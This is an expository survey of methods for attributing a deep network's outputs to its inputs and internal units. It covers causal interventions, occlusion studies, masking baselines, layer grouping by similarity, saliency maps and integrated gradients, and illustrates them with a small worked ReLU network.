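# Attributing a deep network's output to its internal units: causal intervention, backtracking and input gradients

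## Units, activations and the ways to ask what caused an output

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small functions arranged in layers. It takes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, and computes an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Attribution is the study of which parts of the input and which of the network's internal components contributed to a particular output. Reading the network's parameters rarely answers this, because large networks have millions or billions of them, training sets their values automatically, and almost none has a meaning that a person could name.

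Researchers use three families of methods. Interventional methods change something and run the network again. One such method, masking, replaces part of the input with a neutral value, such as a grey square over part of a photograph. Gradient methods compute how fast the output would change with a very small change in each input value. Backtracking starts at the output, or at a component inside the network, and uses a stated rule to pass credit back layer by layer to whatever fed it, until the credit reaches the input.

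### Layers, units and activations

A unit is one internal component whose value a researcher can read and set. Its activation is the value it takes on a given input. In the simplest kind of feedforward network, the activations of one layer depend only on those of the layer before. Each unit multiplies every incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds a constant, the bias:

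z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

*Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), an introductory text, calls z the unit's score. A fixed nonlinear function turns the score into the activation. Training adjusts the weights and biases. After training they no longer change, and only the activations differ from one input to the next.

A common choice for the nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves a positive score unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) gives its slope as 1 for positive scores and 0 otherwise, although the derivative is formally undefined at exactly zero. Attribution is difficult because of nonlinear functions like this one. Without them, any number of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and each input's share of the output would be its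 weight times its value. With ReLU between the layers, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, because together they determine which units are above zero.

The forward pass runs the network from input to output, and the backward pass goes from output to input to compute slopes. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that the forward pass stores the value at every step, and the backward pass then applies the chain rule of calculus, evaluating each slope at the stored values. The slopes therefore hold only for the input that the forward pass has just processed. One backward pass gives the slope of a single output with respect to every input and every unit, whereas carrying derivatives forward would mean repeatedly recomputing those of the later layers. Engineers use the backward pass mainly for training, where they want the slope of the error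 with respect to the weights. Gradient methods of attribution use the same procedure, while backtracking methods may replace the chain rule with another rule.

Researchers choose different units for different kinds of network. In an image classifier, a unit may be a single neuron or a channel, which is a set of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists more candidates for language models. Most language models are transformers, which keep a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, feed-forward neurons work on one position at a time, and both add their results to the stream. Many feed-forward neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also train a second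 model, a sparse autoencoder, to find directions in the activations that have a clearer meaning. They treat each of these directions, called a feature, as a unit.

Nobody has settled which of these is the right level of analysis. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied whole layers of a language model because they had no principled way to group neurons, and they acknowledged that whole layers were probably too coarse.

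### An example network

A very small network is enough to show where the methods part company. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, three hidden units (units that lie between input and output), and one output, y:

h1 = ReLU(x1)

h2 = ReLU(x2)

h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 + h2 − h3

The units h1 and h2 copy their inputs when they are positive. The unit h3 has a bias of −1, so it stays at zero until the two inputs add up to more than 1. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, h3 computes the logical "and". The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* uses the same expression for this purpose.

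At the input (1, 1), the scores of h1 and h2 are both 1, and the score of h3 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. ReLU leaves positive scores unchanged, so all three hidden units equal 1, and the output is y = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Forward passes on a few other inputs give the following results.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
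| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

As long as neither input is negative, y equals the sum of the inputs until that sum reaches 1, where the output saturates and stays at 1. At (1, 1) the sum is well past that point, so it is hard to say which input was responsible. Masking, gradients and backtracking will give different attributions for these four lines of arithmetic.

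### What drives a unit, and what the unit drives

A unit's receptive field is what drives it in the input, and is easy to confuse with its projective field, which is the effect the unit has on the output. For h3 in the example, the receptive field is the region where the inputs add up to more than 1, and the projective field is a weight of −1. On the input (1, 1), all three hidden units have the same activation, so a researcher who recorded only activations could not tell that h3 lowers the output while h1 and h2 raise it.

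"Receptive field" is an old term in neuroscience, and its counterpart came from an early experiment with an artificial network. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, trained a network to work out the curvature of a surface from its shading. The network had 122 input units modelled on cells of the early visual system, 27 hidden units and 24 output units. They used 2,000 images of smoothly curved surfaces under varying light. After some 40,000 presentations, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values.

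Most of the hidden units developed oriented receptive fields, even though the training images contained no sharp edges. Physiologists had generally taken cells with similar receptive fields in the visual cortex for edge detectors. The hidden units' outgoing connections showed what the units were for. Some mainly supplied the direction of the strongest curvature, others indicated whether the surface was convex or concave, and a few appeared to carry the ratio between the surface's largest and smallest curvature.

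In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) concluded that a neuron's function is hard to deduce from its receptive field alone. Their network was small enough that they could read a projective field directly from one layer of weights, yet some of its units still had irregular receptive fields. They allowed that combinations of units might carry information that is not apparent in any single unit.

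In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) define a unit's contribution to an output as the composition of its receptive and projective fields. They point out that activations reflect only the receptive field. An edge in the background of a photograph, for example, may activate many hidden units but have nothing to do with the label. Activations are also never negative after a ReLU, but contributions can be, so a strongly active unit may lower the output, as h3 does.

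The parts of a transformer divide in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues describe a feed-forward neuron as a pair of weight vectors, a key that determines when the neuron activates and a value that it writes to the residual stream. An attention head likewise has one pair of matrices that determines which tokens it draws on and another that determines what it copies from them. The value vector is only the start of a neuron's projective field, however, because every later layer may transform what the neuron writes.

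### The network as a causal model

Researchers can study what a unit does by recording its activation on many inputs and noting what the activation correlates with. In probing, a systematic version of this, they train a small classifier to predict some fact, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from the activations. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out that because a probe relies on correlation, it can succeed on activations that play no causal role in the network's behaviour. To establish a causal role, researchers have to intervene by setting the unit to a value they choose and letting the rest of the network run.

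The standard notation for this comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The survey *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* describes conditioning on T = t as passively observing cases where the variable T has the value t, and do(T = t) as imposing that value whatever T would otherwise have been. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) describe a causal model as a list of equations, one for each variable, that compute each variable from those that directly affect it. The operation do(X = x₀) replaces the equation for X with the constant x₀ and leaves every other equation unchanged.

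In *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, Makhija (2026) works through a chain of three variables in which A takes its value from outside, B equals A plus an outside disturbance, and C equals 2B. The operation do(B = 7) replaces B's equation with the value 7, so C becomes 14 and A keeps its value. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, the operation removes the arrow from A to B and keeps the one from B to C. Makhija gives a computer-checked proof that deleting arrows and replacing equations always leave the same set of dependencies. The diagram omits only the imposed value, so do(B = 7) and do(B = 0) give the same diagram.

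Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) prove in *Neural Network Attributions* that every feedforward network corresponds to a structural causal model. The proof is short because each layer is by construction a function of the one before. The input serves as the outside conditions, and the activations and outputs are the variables it determines. In the example network, the four equations are the whole causal model, and do(h3 = 0) would replace the third with h3 = 0. McGrath and colleagues caution that treating a network as a causal model of its own computation does not show whether it has learned any causal facts about the world.

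This puts the experimenter in an unusually strong position. In most sciences the equations are unknown, and Pearl's wider theory is largely about when an investigator can work out the effect of an intervention from observations alone. With a trained network this inference is unnecessary, because anyone who has the weights has every equation and can compute the result of any intervention by running the network with that change. McGrath and colleagues note that researchers can also read all the variables at once and carry out long chains of interventions quickly.

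In 1987, Sejnowski and Lehky described the wiring of the cerebral cortex as uncertain, and noted that even a complete wiring diagram would leave out membrane properties that a circuit's behaviour depends on. They thought physiologists could infer a neuron's projective field only indirectly, by examining the next stage of processing. Recording techniques have improved since, but no one can yet set every neuron in a brain to a chosen value and replay the same moment. For an artificial network, the remaining difficulties are its size and the lack of any obvious meaning in most of its variables.

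Even with full control over the network, the results can be hard to interpret, because changing one unit also affects the units after it. McGrath and colleagues therefore distinguish two effects. The total effect includes all the downstream changes. The direct effect is what remains when all the other units are held at their original values. Makhija gives an example in which the two differ. Let A be 0 or 1, let B copy A, and let Y be 1 only when A and B differ. Changing A from 0 to 1 also changes B, so Y stays at 0 and the total effect is zero. If B is held at 0, the same change turns Y into 1, which is the direct effect.

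Something similar happens in real models. McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter language model, replacing the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer then often increased its support for the model's top-ranked next word, while some feed-forward layers that normally suppress that word suppressed it less. Around the middle of the network, these responses made up for roughly 70% of the lost support. A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that a unit did not contribute to the output.

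### Effects on one input and effects on average

The effects described so far concern one input at a time. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call such an effect the individual causal effect. It is the output when a researcher sets one variable to a chosen value on a given input, minus the output without the intervention. To compute their average causal effect, the researcher sets the variable to the same value, averages the output over the other input variables as they vary in the data, and subtracts a baseline. Their preferred baseline is the mean of that average output over the whole range of values the variable could take.

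Average effects support general statements about a network that individual effects cannot. On the Iris dataset of flower measurements, curves of each measurement's average effect showed that small petals moved the network towards one species and large petals towards another. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also argue that individual effects can mislead, because interactions with the other inputs may conceal how much a variable matters. Averages can conceal this too. If switching off a unit raises the output by 3 on half of all inputs and lowers it by 3 on the rest, the average effect is zero, although the unit matters every time. Someone who wants to know why a classifier mislabelled one photograph needs the individual effect, since the average may even have the wrong sign for that photograph.

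To measure an individual effect, the researcher has to choose a replacement value for the unit, and the result depends on the choice. One option is to use the unit's value on another input, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of such experiments, calls an interchange intervention. McGrath and colleagues took replacements from 15 alternative prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between them, so they averaged the results. The average is still an effect on one input, because the prompt under study stayed the same.

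Averaging over inputs does not address redundancy, as another experiment by Chattopadhyay and colleagues illustrates. They trained a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one value at a time, on artificial sequences whose first three values each carried the class label and whose remaining values were noise. It reached 98.94% accuracy. They then replaced each informative value in turn with noise, across a million test sequences. Replacing the first value changed 1,956 predictions, the second changed 9, and the third changed none.

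From the data alone, the third value would have looked as informative as the first. Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that the network had never used the third value. They may well be right, but replacing one value at a time cannot quite establish that. Replacing even the first value changed only about 0.2% of predictions, so the values left in place were nearly always enough to give the same answer. The third value might still matter on sequences where the other two are missing, and testing this would require replacing several values together.

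## Covering parts of an image and recording what hidden units do

Most masking experiments compare the network's outputs with and without the mask, but the same runs also produce activations for every hidden unit. The mask's effect on a hidden unit is the change in that unit's activation.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, made both comparisons in a convolutional neural network (CNN), an image network built from channels. Their Places-CNN had learned to recognise 205 categories of scene, such as bedrooms and bookstores, from 2.4 million photographs labelled by scene but not by object. They compared it with ImageNet-CNN, which has the same architecture but had learned 1,000 categories of object.

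Zhou and colleagues first tested which objects affected the network's output. Starting with photographs whose objects people had outlined by hand, they repeatedly removed the object whose loss least reduced the score for the correct scene category, and stopped when the network misclassified the image. What remained was roughly the minimum the network needed. For bedrooms, this included the bed in 87% of cases, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. For bookstores, it included a bookcase in 96%. The network seemed to recognise scenes by their objects, so the researchers then looked for units that detect objects.

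### Mapping a unit's receptive field

To find what drives a single unit, they used the following procedure:

1. Run 200,000 images through the network and select those that activate the unit most.
2. Make about 5,000 copies of each selected image. Each copy has one small patch of random values, 11 by 11 pixels, and the patch moves in steps of 3 pixels from copy to copy.
3. Run every copy and record how far the unit's activation differs from its value on the original image.
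4. Arrange these differences by the position of the patch. The result is a discrepancy map, with large values where covering the image mattered to the unit.
5. Shift each map so that its centre is the place where the unit was most active, and average the maps over the selected images.

The averaged map is the unit's empirical receptive field. The theoretical receptive field is the whole region of the image connected to the unit, and it depends only on the network's architecture. Zhou and colleagues treated both fields as squares and compared their side lengths in pixels.

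| Layer of Places-CNN | Theoretical size | Measured size |
|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 |

The gap between the measured and theoretical fields widens with depth. In pool5, the deepest of these layers, the measured field covers only about 14% of the theoretical area. The measured sizes were almost the same in ImageNet-CNN.

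Small patches may make a unit's receptive field look smaller than it is. If either of two regions is enough to activate the unit, covering only one changes its activation little, so the map may be blank at both. The procedure also starts from the images that activate a unit most, so the map describes the unit near its maximum and may not hold for weaker responses.

Step 5 assumes that a unit's position in its layer corresponds to a place in the image. This is reasonable for a CNN but less so for a vision transformer, which treats patches of the image as tokens, because attention can bring information to a token from anywhere in the image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found that the patches where a feature is active often accompany the cause of its activation without being the cause. They treated the feature's activation as the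 output to explain and used attribution methods to find the patches that drove it. One feature, which they call "roaring face", needed eyes and a nose together, not merely an open mouth. In patch-insertion tests, patches found by attribution restored or suppressed the features' activations more effectively than patches chosen by activation.

### Units that detect objects

Zhou and colleagues then asked online workers to name what each unit responds to. The workers saw the 60 images that activated the unit most, each showing only the region where the unit was active. They described the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups ranging from simple colours to whole scenes. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images.

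In pool5 of Places-CNN, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen detected buildings, nine detected people, and six detected lamps, each responding to a particular type. The number of units that detected an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared in an annotated set of scenes, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative object.

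We would expect that second correlation if the classifier relied on these units, but it is a correlation across kinds of object, and Zhou and colleagues changed only the input, not the units themselves. Their experiment gives good evidence that a bed in the picture activates certain units, but it does not establish that those units help the network recognise a bedroom.

### The average effect of an input on a unit

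A single discrepancy map contains individual effects, all of them for one image. Chattopadhyay and colleagues define their average causal effect for an output of the network, but the definition can be adapted to a hidden unit, because the part of the network that leads up to a unit is itself a network with that unit as its output. The average causal effect on unit h of setting input xᵢ to the value α is then

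ACE(xᵢ = α → h) = E[h | do(xᵢ = α)] − E_α′[ E[h | do(xᵢ = α′)] ]

E means an average. The first term averages over the other inputs. The second term is the baseline, which averages the first term over every value α′ that xᵢ can take.

In the example network, suppose that x1 and x2 are independent and each is 0 or 1 equally often. If x1 is 1, h3 equals x2 and averages 0.5. If x1 is 0, h3 is always 0. The baseline is the mean of these two averages, 0.25, so setting x1 to 1 has an average effect of +0.25 on h3. For the output y, the two averages are 1 and 0.5 and the baseline is 0.75, so the average effect is again +0.25. On the input (1, 1), however, setting x1 to 0 leaves y unchanged.

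The calculation assumes that the inputs do not cause one another. Chattopadhyay and colleagues defend this for images by pointing out that someone can paint over part of a picture without altering the neighbouring pixels. A harder problem for photographs is that a fixed pixel is rarely a meaningful variable, since a lamp may appear anywhere in the frame. Zhou and colleagues partly avoid this by aligning their maps on the unit's response before averaging them.

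### Whether people can predict the effect of an occlusion

Someone who understands what activates a unit should be able to predict how covering part of an image will affect it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* to evaluate feature visualisations, which are synthetic images made by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until a chosen unit is highly active. Supporters believed that these images isolate the cause of a unit's activation better than photographs do, because in photographs a dog's eyes, for example, usually appear with a dog's face.

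The experiment used channels of InceptionV1, a CNN that classifies objects. For each channel, Zimmermann and colleagues took photographs that activated it strongly and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels with the average colour of the pixels underneath. They kept two copies of each photograph, one with the square placed where it reduced the activation most and one with it placed where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each participant first saw nine reference images of one type: feature visualisations, strongly activating photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. A further group saw no references. The researchers recruited 323 people online, with 50 in each condition of the main experiment.

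Participants chose correctly in about 67% of trials with feature visualisations, 66% to 67% with the other kinds of reference image, and 60% with no references. Two of the researchers also did the task and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the recruits. Someone who knew nothing about the channel could have scored about 63% by always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered.

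The visualisations therefore helped a little, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no advantage over ordinary photographs. One likely reason is that a visualisation shows what maximises a unit's activation, whereas the task depends on how much the activation falls when part of a real photograph is covered. The result is also a reason for some caution about Zhou and colleagues' labels, because the workers saw only strongly activating images. A label may fit all of those images and still be a poor guide to how covering part of an image changes the unit's activation.

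Accuracy varied widely between channels and tended to be higher when the two occlusions differed more in their effect. Some trials were probably hard because the two effects were so similar. Zimmermann and colleagues also note that squares of a fixed size can only approximately cover the responsible part of an image.

### Covering several regions together

Covering one square at a time has a more basic limitation, which appears in the example network at the input (1, 1). The table gives the change in each value when a mask sets one or both inputs to 0.

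| Masked | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Masking either input alone leaves the output y at 1, so neither appears to matter, but masking both lowers y to 0. The interaction, which is the part of the joint effect that the single effects leave out, is f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, where f is the network's output. It comes entirely from h3, the only unit that combines the two inputs.

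Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 5,000 positions for a patch give about 12.5 million pairs. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) replaces this search with an optimisation. The algorithm fixes how much of the image to preserve, blurs the rest, and adjusts the shape of the preserved region until the output is as high as possible. Repeating this for different amounts gives the smallest region that keeps the output above a chosen level. The same method can maximise an intermediate activation instead of a class score.

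The method allows only smooth masks because an unrestricted search tends to find odd patterns that exploit quirks of the network. In 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images tested, the class score rose as the preserved area grew, until it matched the score of the whole image.

The answer also depends on whether we search for what to keep or what to delete. In the example, keeping either x1 or x2 is enough to hold y at 1, so there are two equally good smallest regions. A mask has to delete both inputs to bring y down to 0.

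### Choosing what to put under the mask

Masking an input always replaces it with some other value, called the baseline. In the example, masking both inputs with 0 takes y to 0. If the baseline is 0.5, the average of an input that is 0 or 1 equally often, the masked input is (0.5, 0.5) and y stays at 1. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether the same two inputs account for all of the output or none of it.

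The problem arises even without nonlinear units. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) considers a linear model, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Replacing the input xᵢ with zero changes the output by |wᵢxᵢ|, where wᵢ is the input's weight. Adding noise ξ to the input changes the output by wᵢξ. An input with a small value and a large weight can therefore look unimportant in the first test and important in the second. Picard and colleagues prove that different attribution methods perform best under these two baselines. The ranking of more than 15 methods also changed with the baseline in a large image classifier.

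A good baseline should remove information without producing an image unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues tested existing baselines, including filling the gap with plausible content from a generative model, and none did both well. With most of them, the classifier still confidently predicted a class for an image made up only of the baseline. Picard and colleagues propose optimising an image until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are close to zero, which improves the trade-off but makes the baseline specific to one model.

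The consequences can be serious in medicine. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they covered irrelevant parts of the scan with black patches, its answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on unmasked images:

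bias = D_KL(class frequencies on masked images ‖ class frequencies on unmasked images)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the frequencies are identical and grows as they differ more. The measure is imperfect because random masks sometimes hide the tumour, and then "healthy" is the appropriate answer. But the shift persisted when Sridhar and colleagues did not cover the central patches where tumours were most likely to be.

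Existing remedies fill the covered regions with more realistic content, retrain the model on masked images, or change its architecture so that it can ignore those regions. Sridhar and colleagues propose a linear correction of the model's output scores, which takes less computation, and find it competitive with retraining. However, it is of little use for studying hidden units because it acts after they have processed the unnatural image. For example, a unit that detects edges may still respond to the border of a black patch.

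Black or average values may also indicate a diagnosis themselves. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) adds the average of all healthy training images as another replacement option, but the results of masking tests still varied with the replacement used. It concludes that such tests do not meaningfully measure attribution quality in that setting.

### Grouping layers by how similar they are

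Recording every layer under masking produces more numbers than anyone can read. *Neural Networks Decoded* (Diallo, Belle and Patras, 2024) simplifies these recordings with a method called TRACER. TRACER replaces selected inputs with a baseline value, records all layers on the original and masked inputs, and merges neighbouring layers with similar activations into groups called causal nodes. For one handwritten digit classified by AlexNet, an early image network, it reduced eight recorded layers to four nodes.

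The similarity measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, TRACER builds a table K that has a row and a column for every input. Each entry multiplies the layer's activations on two inputs unit by unit and adds up the products, so it is large when the two inputs produce strong and similar activations. CKA then compares the tables of two layers:

CKA(K₁, K₂) = HSIC(K₁, K₂) / √(HSIC(K₁, K₁) × HSIC(K₂, K₂))

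HSIC is, up to a constant factor, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two tables after both are centred. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and TRACER merges neighbouring layers when their CKA is at least 1 − ε, for a small chosen ε.

Diallo and colleagues present a theorem that a merged group has the same influence on the output as its first layer alone. Their proof infers from similar activations that the layers are "functionally redundant", without justifying that step. A second theorem, that similarity is necessary and sufficient for a causal node, relies on a definition that already includes the similarity threshold. TRACER also does not change a layer to see what happens to the output.

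Adding a layer to the example network gives a counterexample. Suppose the new layer comes after the hidden units and swaps the values of h1 and h3, and we rearrange the output weights so that y stays the same for every input. The layers before and after the swap hold the same numbers in a different order, so their tables are identical and CKA is 1. But the extra layer isn't redundant, because removing it changes the output to −h1 + h2 + h3, which at the input (1, 0) is −1 instead of 1.

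Experiments on language models suggest that similarity is informative but not sufficient. In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) measured how much each layer's computation depends on the layer before it by running the model with both layers, with each alone, and with neither. Across seven models, pairs of layers with more similar activations tended to be less dependent on each other, which gives some support to TRACER's approach. But when Kim and Lim used similarity and dependence to choose layers for removal, the two criteria often led to the same choices in one family of models and to different choices in another model, Amber. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) also finds that similarity between features in neighbouring layers is at least a weak indicator of one feature's effect on the other.

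In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested interchangeability more directly in a language model with four parallel residual streams. They set two streams to zero and then restored one of them. For one pair with fairly similar activations, restoring the first stream reversed about 67% of the damage to the model's predictions, while restoring the second reversed about 82%. The groups also depend on the similarity measure. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) merged the 28 layers of a language model into 14, and grouping by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of activation vectors, worked better than grouping by CKA.

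Guided by TRACER, Diallo and colleagues designed a network with 0.06 million parameters to replace AlexNet, which had 11.7 million, and accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 99.64% to 99.48%. But they trained the smaller network from scratch on the same data. Its accuracy shows that a small network can learn the task, but each layer of the original could still have done something different from the others.

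### An effect on a unit and an effect on the output

TRACER also reports an average causal effect for each group of layers, but this measures how much masking the input changes the group's own activations. Zhou and colleagues' discrepancy maps likewise show how much covering part of an image changes a unit's activation. Neither method tests how those activations affect the output.

At the input (1, 1) in the example, masking x1 lowers h1 and h3 by 1 each. If the network had a fourth hidden unit, h4 = ReLU(x1), with an outgoing weight of 0, masking x1 would lower it by 1 too. But h1 raises the output, h3 lowers it, and h4 has no influence on it, so a change in a hidden unit under masking does not show that the unit affects the output. An unchanged output y does not show that the changed units have no influence on it either, because h1 and h3 both affect y and their changes cancel.

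To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to intervene on the units themselves, for example by switching them off. In language models, researchers may corrupt words in the prompt instead of covering pixels, but a change in a unit's activation still doesn't show that the unit affected the answer.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, separately measured where a cue changes the activations of image classifiers and how much the activations at the cue's location affect the prediction. They paired each image with a version with one cue removed, such as the background behind a bird. At every layer, they recorded what share of the change in activations was at the cue's original location. They then copied the activations at that location from the cue-free run into the original run and measured how much of the cue's effect on the prediction disappeared.

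In 80% to 89% of cases, depending on the dataset and network, the change in activations began to spread beyond the cue's location before the copying lost its effect. Over some layers, copying activations at the original location could still undo much of the cue's influence, even though a growing share of the change was elsewhere. In most cases the copying stopped having much effect at some point, typically around 57% to 66% of the way through the network.

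## Gradients of the output with respect to the input

A single backward pass gives the gradient of the output with respect to every input value, using only the original input. Masking, by contrast, needs a separate run of the network for each region tested and a replacement value for each run.

The input gradient for xᵢ is the partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ, where F is the network's output as a function of its inputs. Written as an intervention on the input x, it is

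∂F/∂xᵢ = [F(x) under do(xᵢ = xᵢ + ε) − F(x)] / ε, in the limit as ε goes to 0

The gradient for an input xᵢ is the change in the output divided by the change in xᵢ, for a vanishingly small change with the other inputs held fixed. It measures the effect of that small change exactly, but it can't be used to infer the effect of removing the input. In the example network at (2, 0), a small change to x₁ leaves y at 1, so the gradient for x₁ is 0, but masking x₁ by setting it to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0.

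A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so within that range the gradient can also be used to calculate exactly how larger changes to the input affect the output. The gradient alone isn't enough to determine how far that range extends.

### Saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a class score. They began with a linear classifier, whose score for an image I is w·I + b, and where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a particular image I₀ a first-order Taylor expansion gives

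S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The gradient of the output with respect to the input takes the place of the weights in a linear model. Simonyan and colleagues drew a saliency map by taking the gradient's absolute value at each pixel and, for colour images, keeping the largest value across the three colour channels.

They tested the maps by using them to locate objects. Their network had learned 1,000 categories from 1.2 million images, with no information about where the objects were. For each test photograph, they treated the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the least salient 30% as samples of the background. A segmentation algorithm then used colour to extend these samples into an outline. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which allowed five guesses per image, the method had an error rate of 46.4%. The winning entry had an error rate of 29.9% and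 the group's own entry from the previous year had 50.0%, and both had been trained using object locations.

The gradients clearly carried information about where the object was, although the colour segmentation also helped locate it. Object location is also an imperfect standard for judging attribution maps. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, object that a good map should show when a network relies on the background, but a test against object outlines would penalise the map for doing so.

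Taking the absolute value of the gradient discards the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. A common alternative, gradient times input, keeps the sign and scores each input as xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that this product measures something different from the gradient. Their example is a model that predicts the capital from two investments after ten years as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, show where an extra pound would earn more. If someone has put £1,000 into the first investment and £10 into the second, the products are 1,050 and 100, which show where the capital came from. In a linear model, the product is exactly what the output would lose if the input were zero, but in a deep network it only estimates that loss by extrapolating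 from the slope at one point.

### Saturation

At the input (1, 1) in the example network, that extrapolation fails. The input x1 affects the output through h1 with a slope of +1 and through h3 with a slope of −1. These cancel, so the gradient for x1 is 0, as is the gradient for x2 by symmetry, and gradient times input is also 0 for both. Yet masking both inputs lowers y to 0, so together they made a difference. The gradient doesn't reflect this because it describes only the flat region where the output has already saturated.

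The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* describes the same problem in a 22-layer Inception network. The network gave the label "fireboat" a probability of 0.999961 for a photograph of one, but gradient times input, summed over the whole image, came to only 0.000046. The map of these products highlighted pixels that were below a bridge and seemed unrelated to the boat. When the researchers varied the photograph's brightness from black to the original level, the probability rose steeply at first and was nearly flat above about 20% of the original brightness.

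Some of that flatness comes from the network's last step, which converts class scores into probabilities. The slope of a probability p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), which here is about 0.00004. Simonyan and colleagues avoided this part of the problem by differentiating the score instead of the probability, but they could not avoid saturation in the layers below, which is the kind the example network has.

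### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradients over the whole route from a baseline to the input, including the part where the output is still rising. For an input x and a baseline x′, the integrated gradient of the i-th input is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As the fraction α increases from 0 to 1, the path runs in a straight line from the baseline to the input. In practice, a program averages the gradients at evenly spaced points along this line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct value, though a translation model needed up to 1,000.

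In the example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α). Both gradients are 1 until α reaches 0.5, when h3 turns on and they drop to 0. Each gradient averages 0.5 along the line, so each input receives a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the output of 1.

The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. To prove it, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point of the line:

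g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ, by the chain rule

F(x) − F(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = Σᵢ IGᵢ

The corners of the ReLU function do no harm as long as the line merely crosses them.

Masking x1 alone at (1, 1) had no effect on y, whereas integrated gradients give x1 half the credit. Neither result is wrong, because the two methods measure changes in y along different paths. Ancona and colleagues note that masking one input with zero gives the same result as moving that input alone from zero to its actual value, averaging its gradient along the way, and multiplying by the input. For x1 this path runs from (0, 1) to (1, 1), where the output is flat throughout. Integrated gradients move both inputs together, so their path crosses the region where the output rises.

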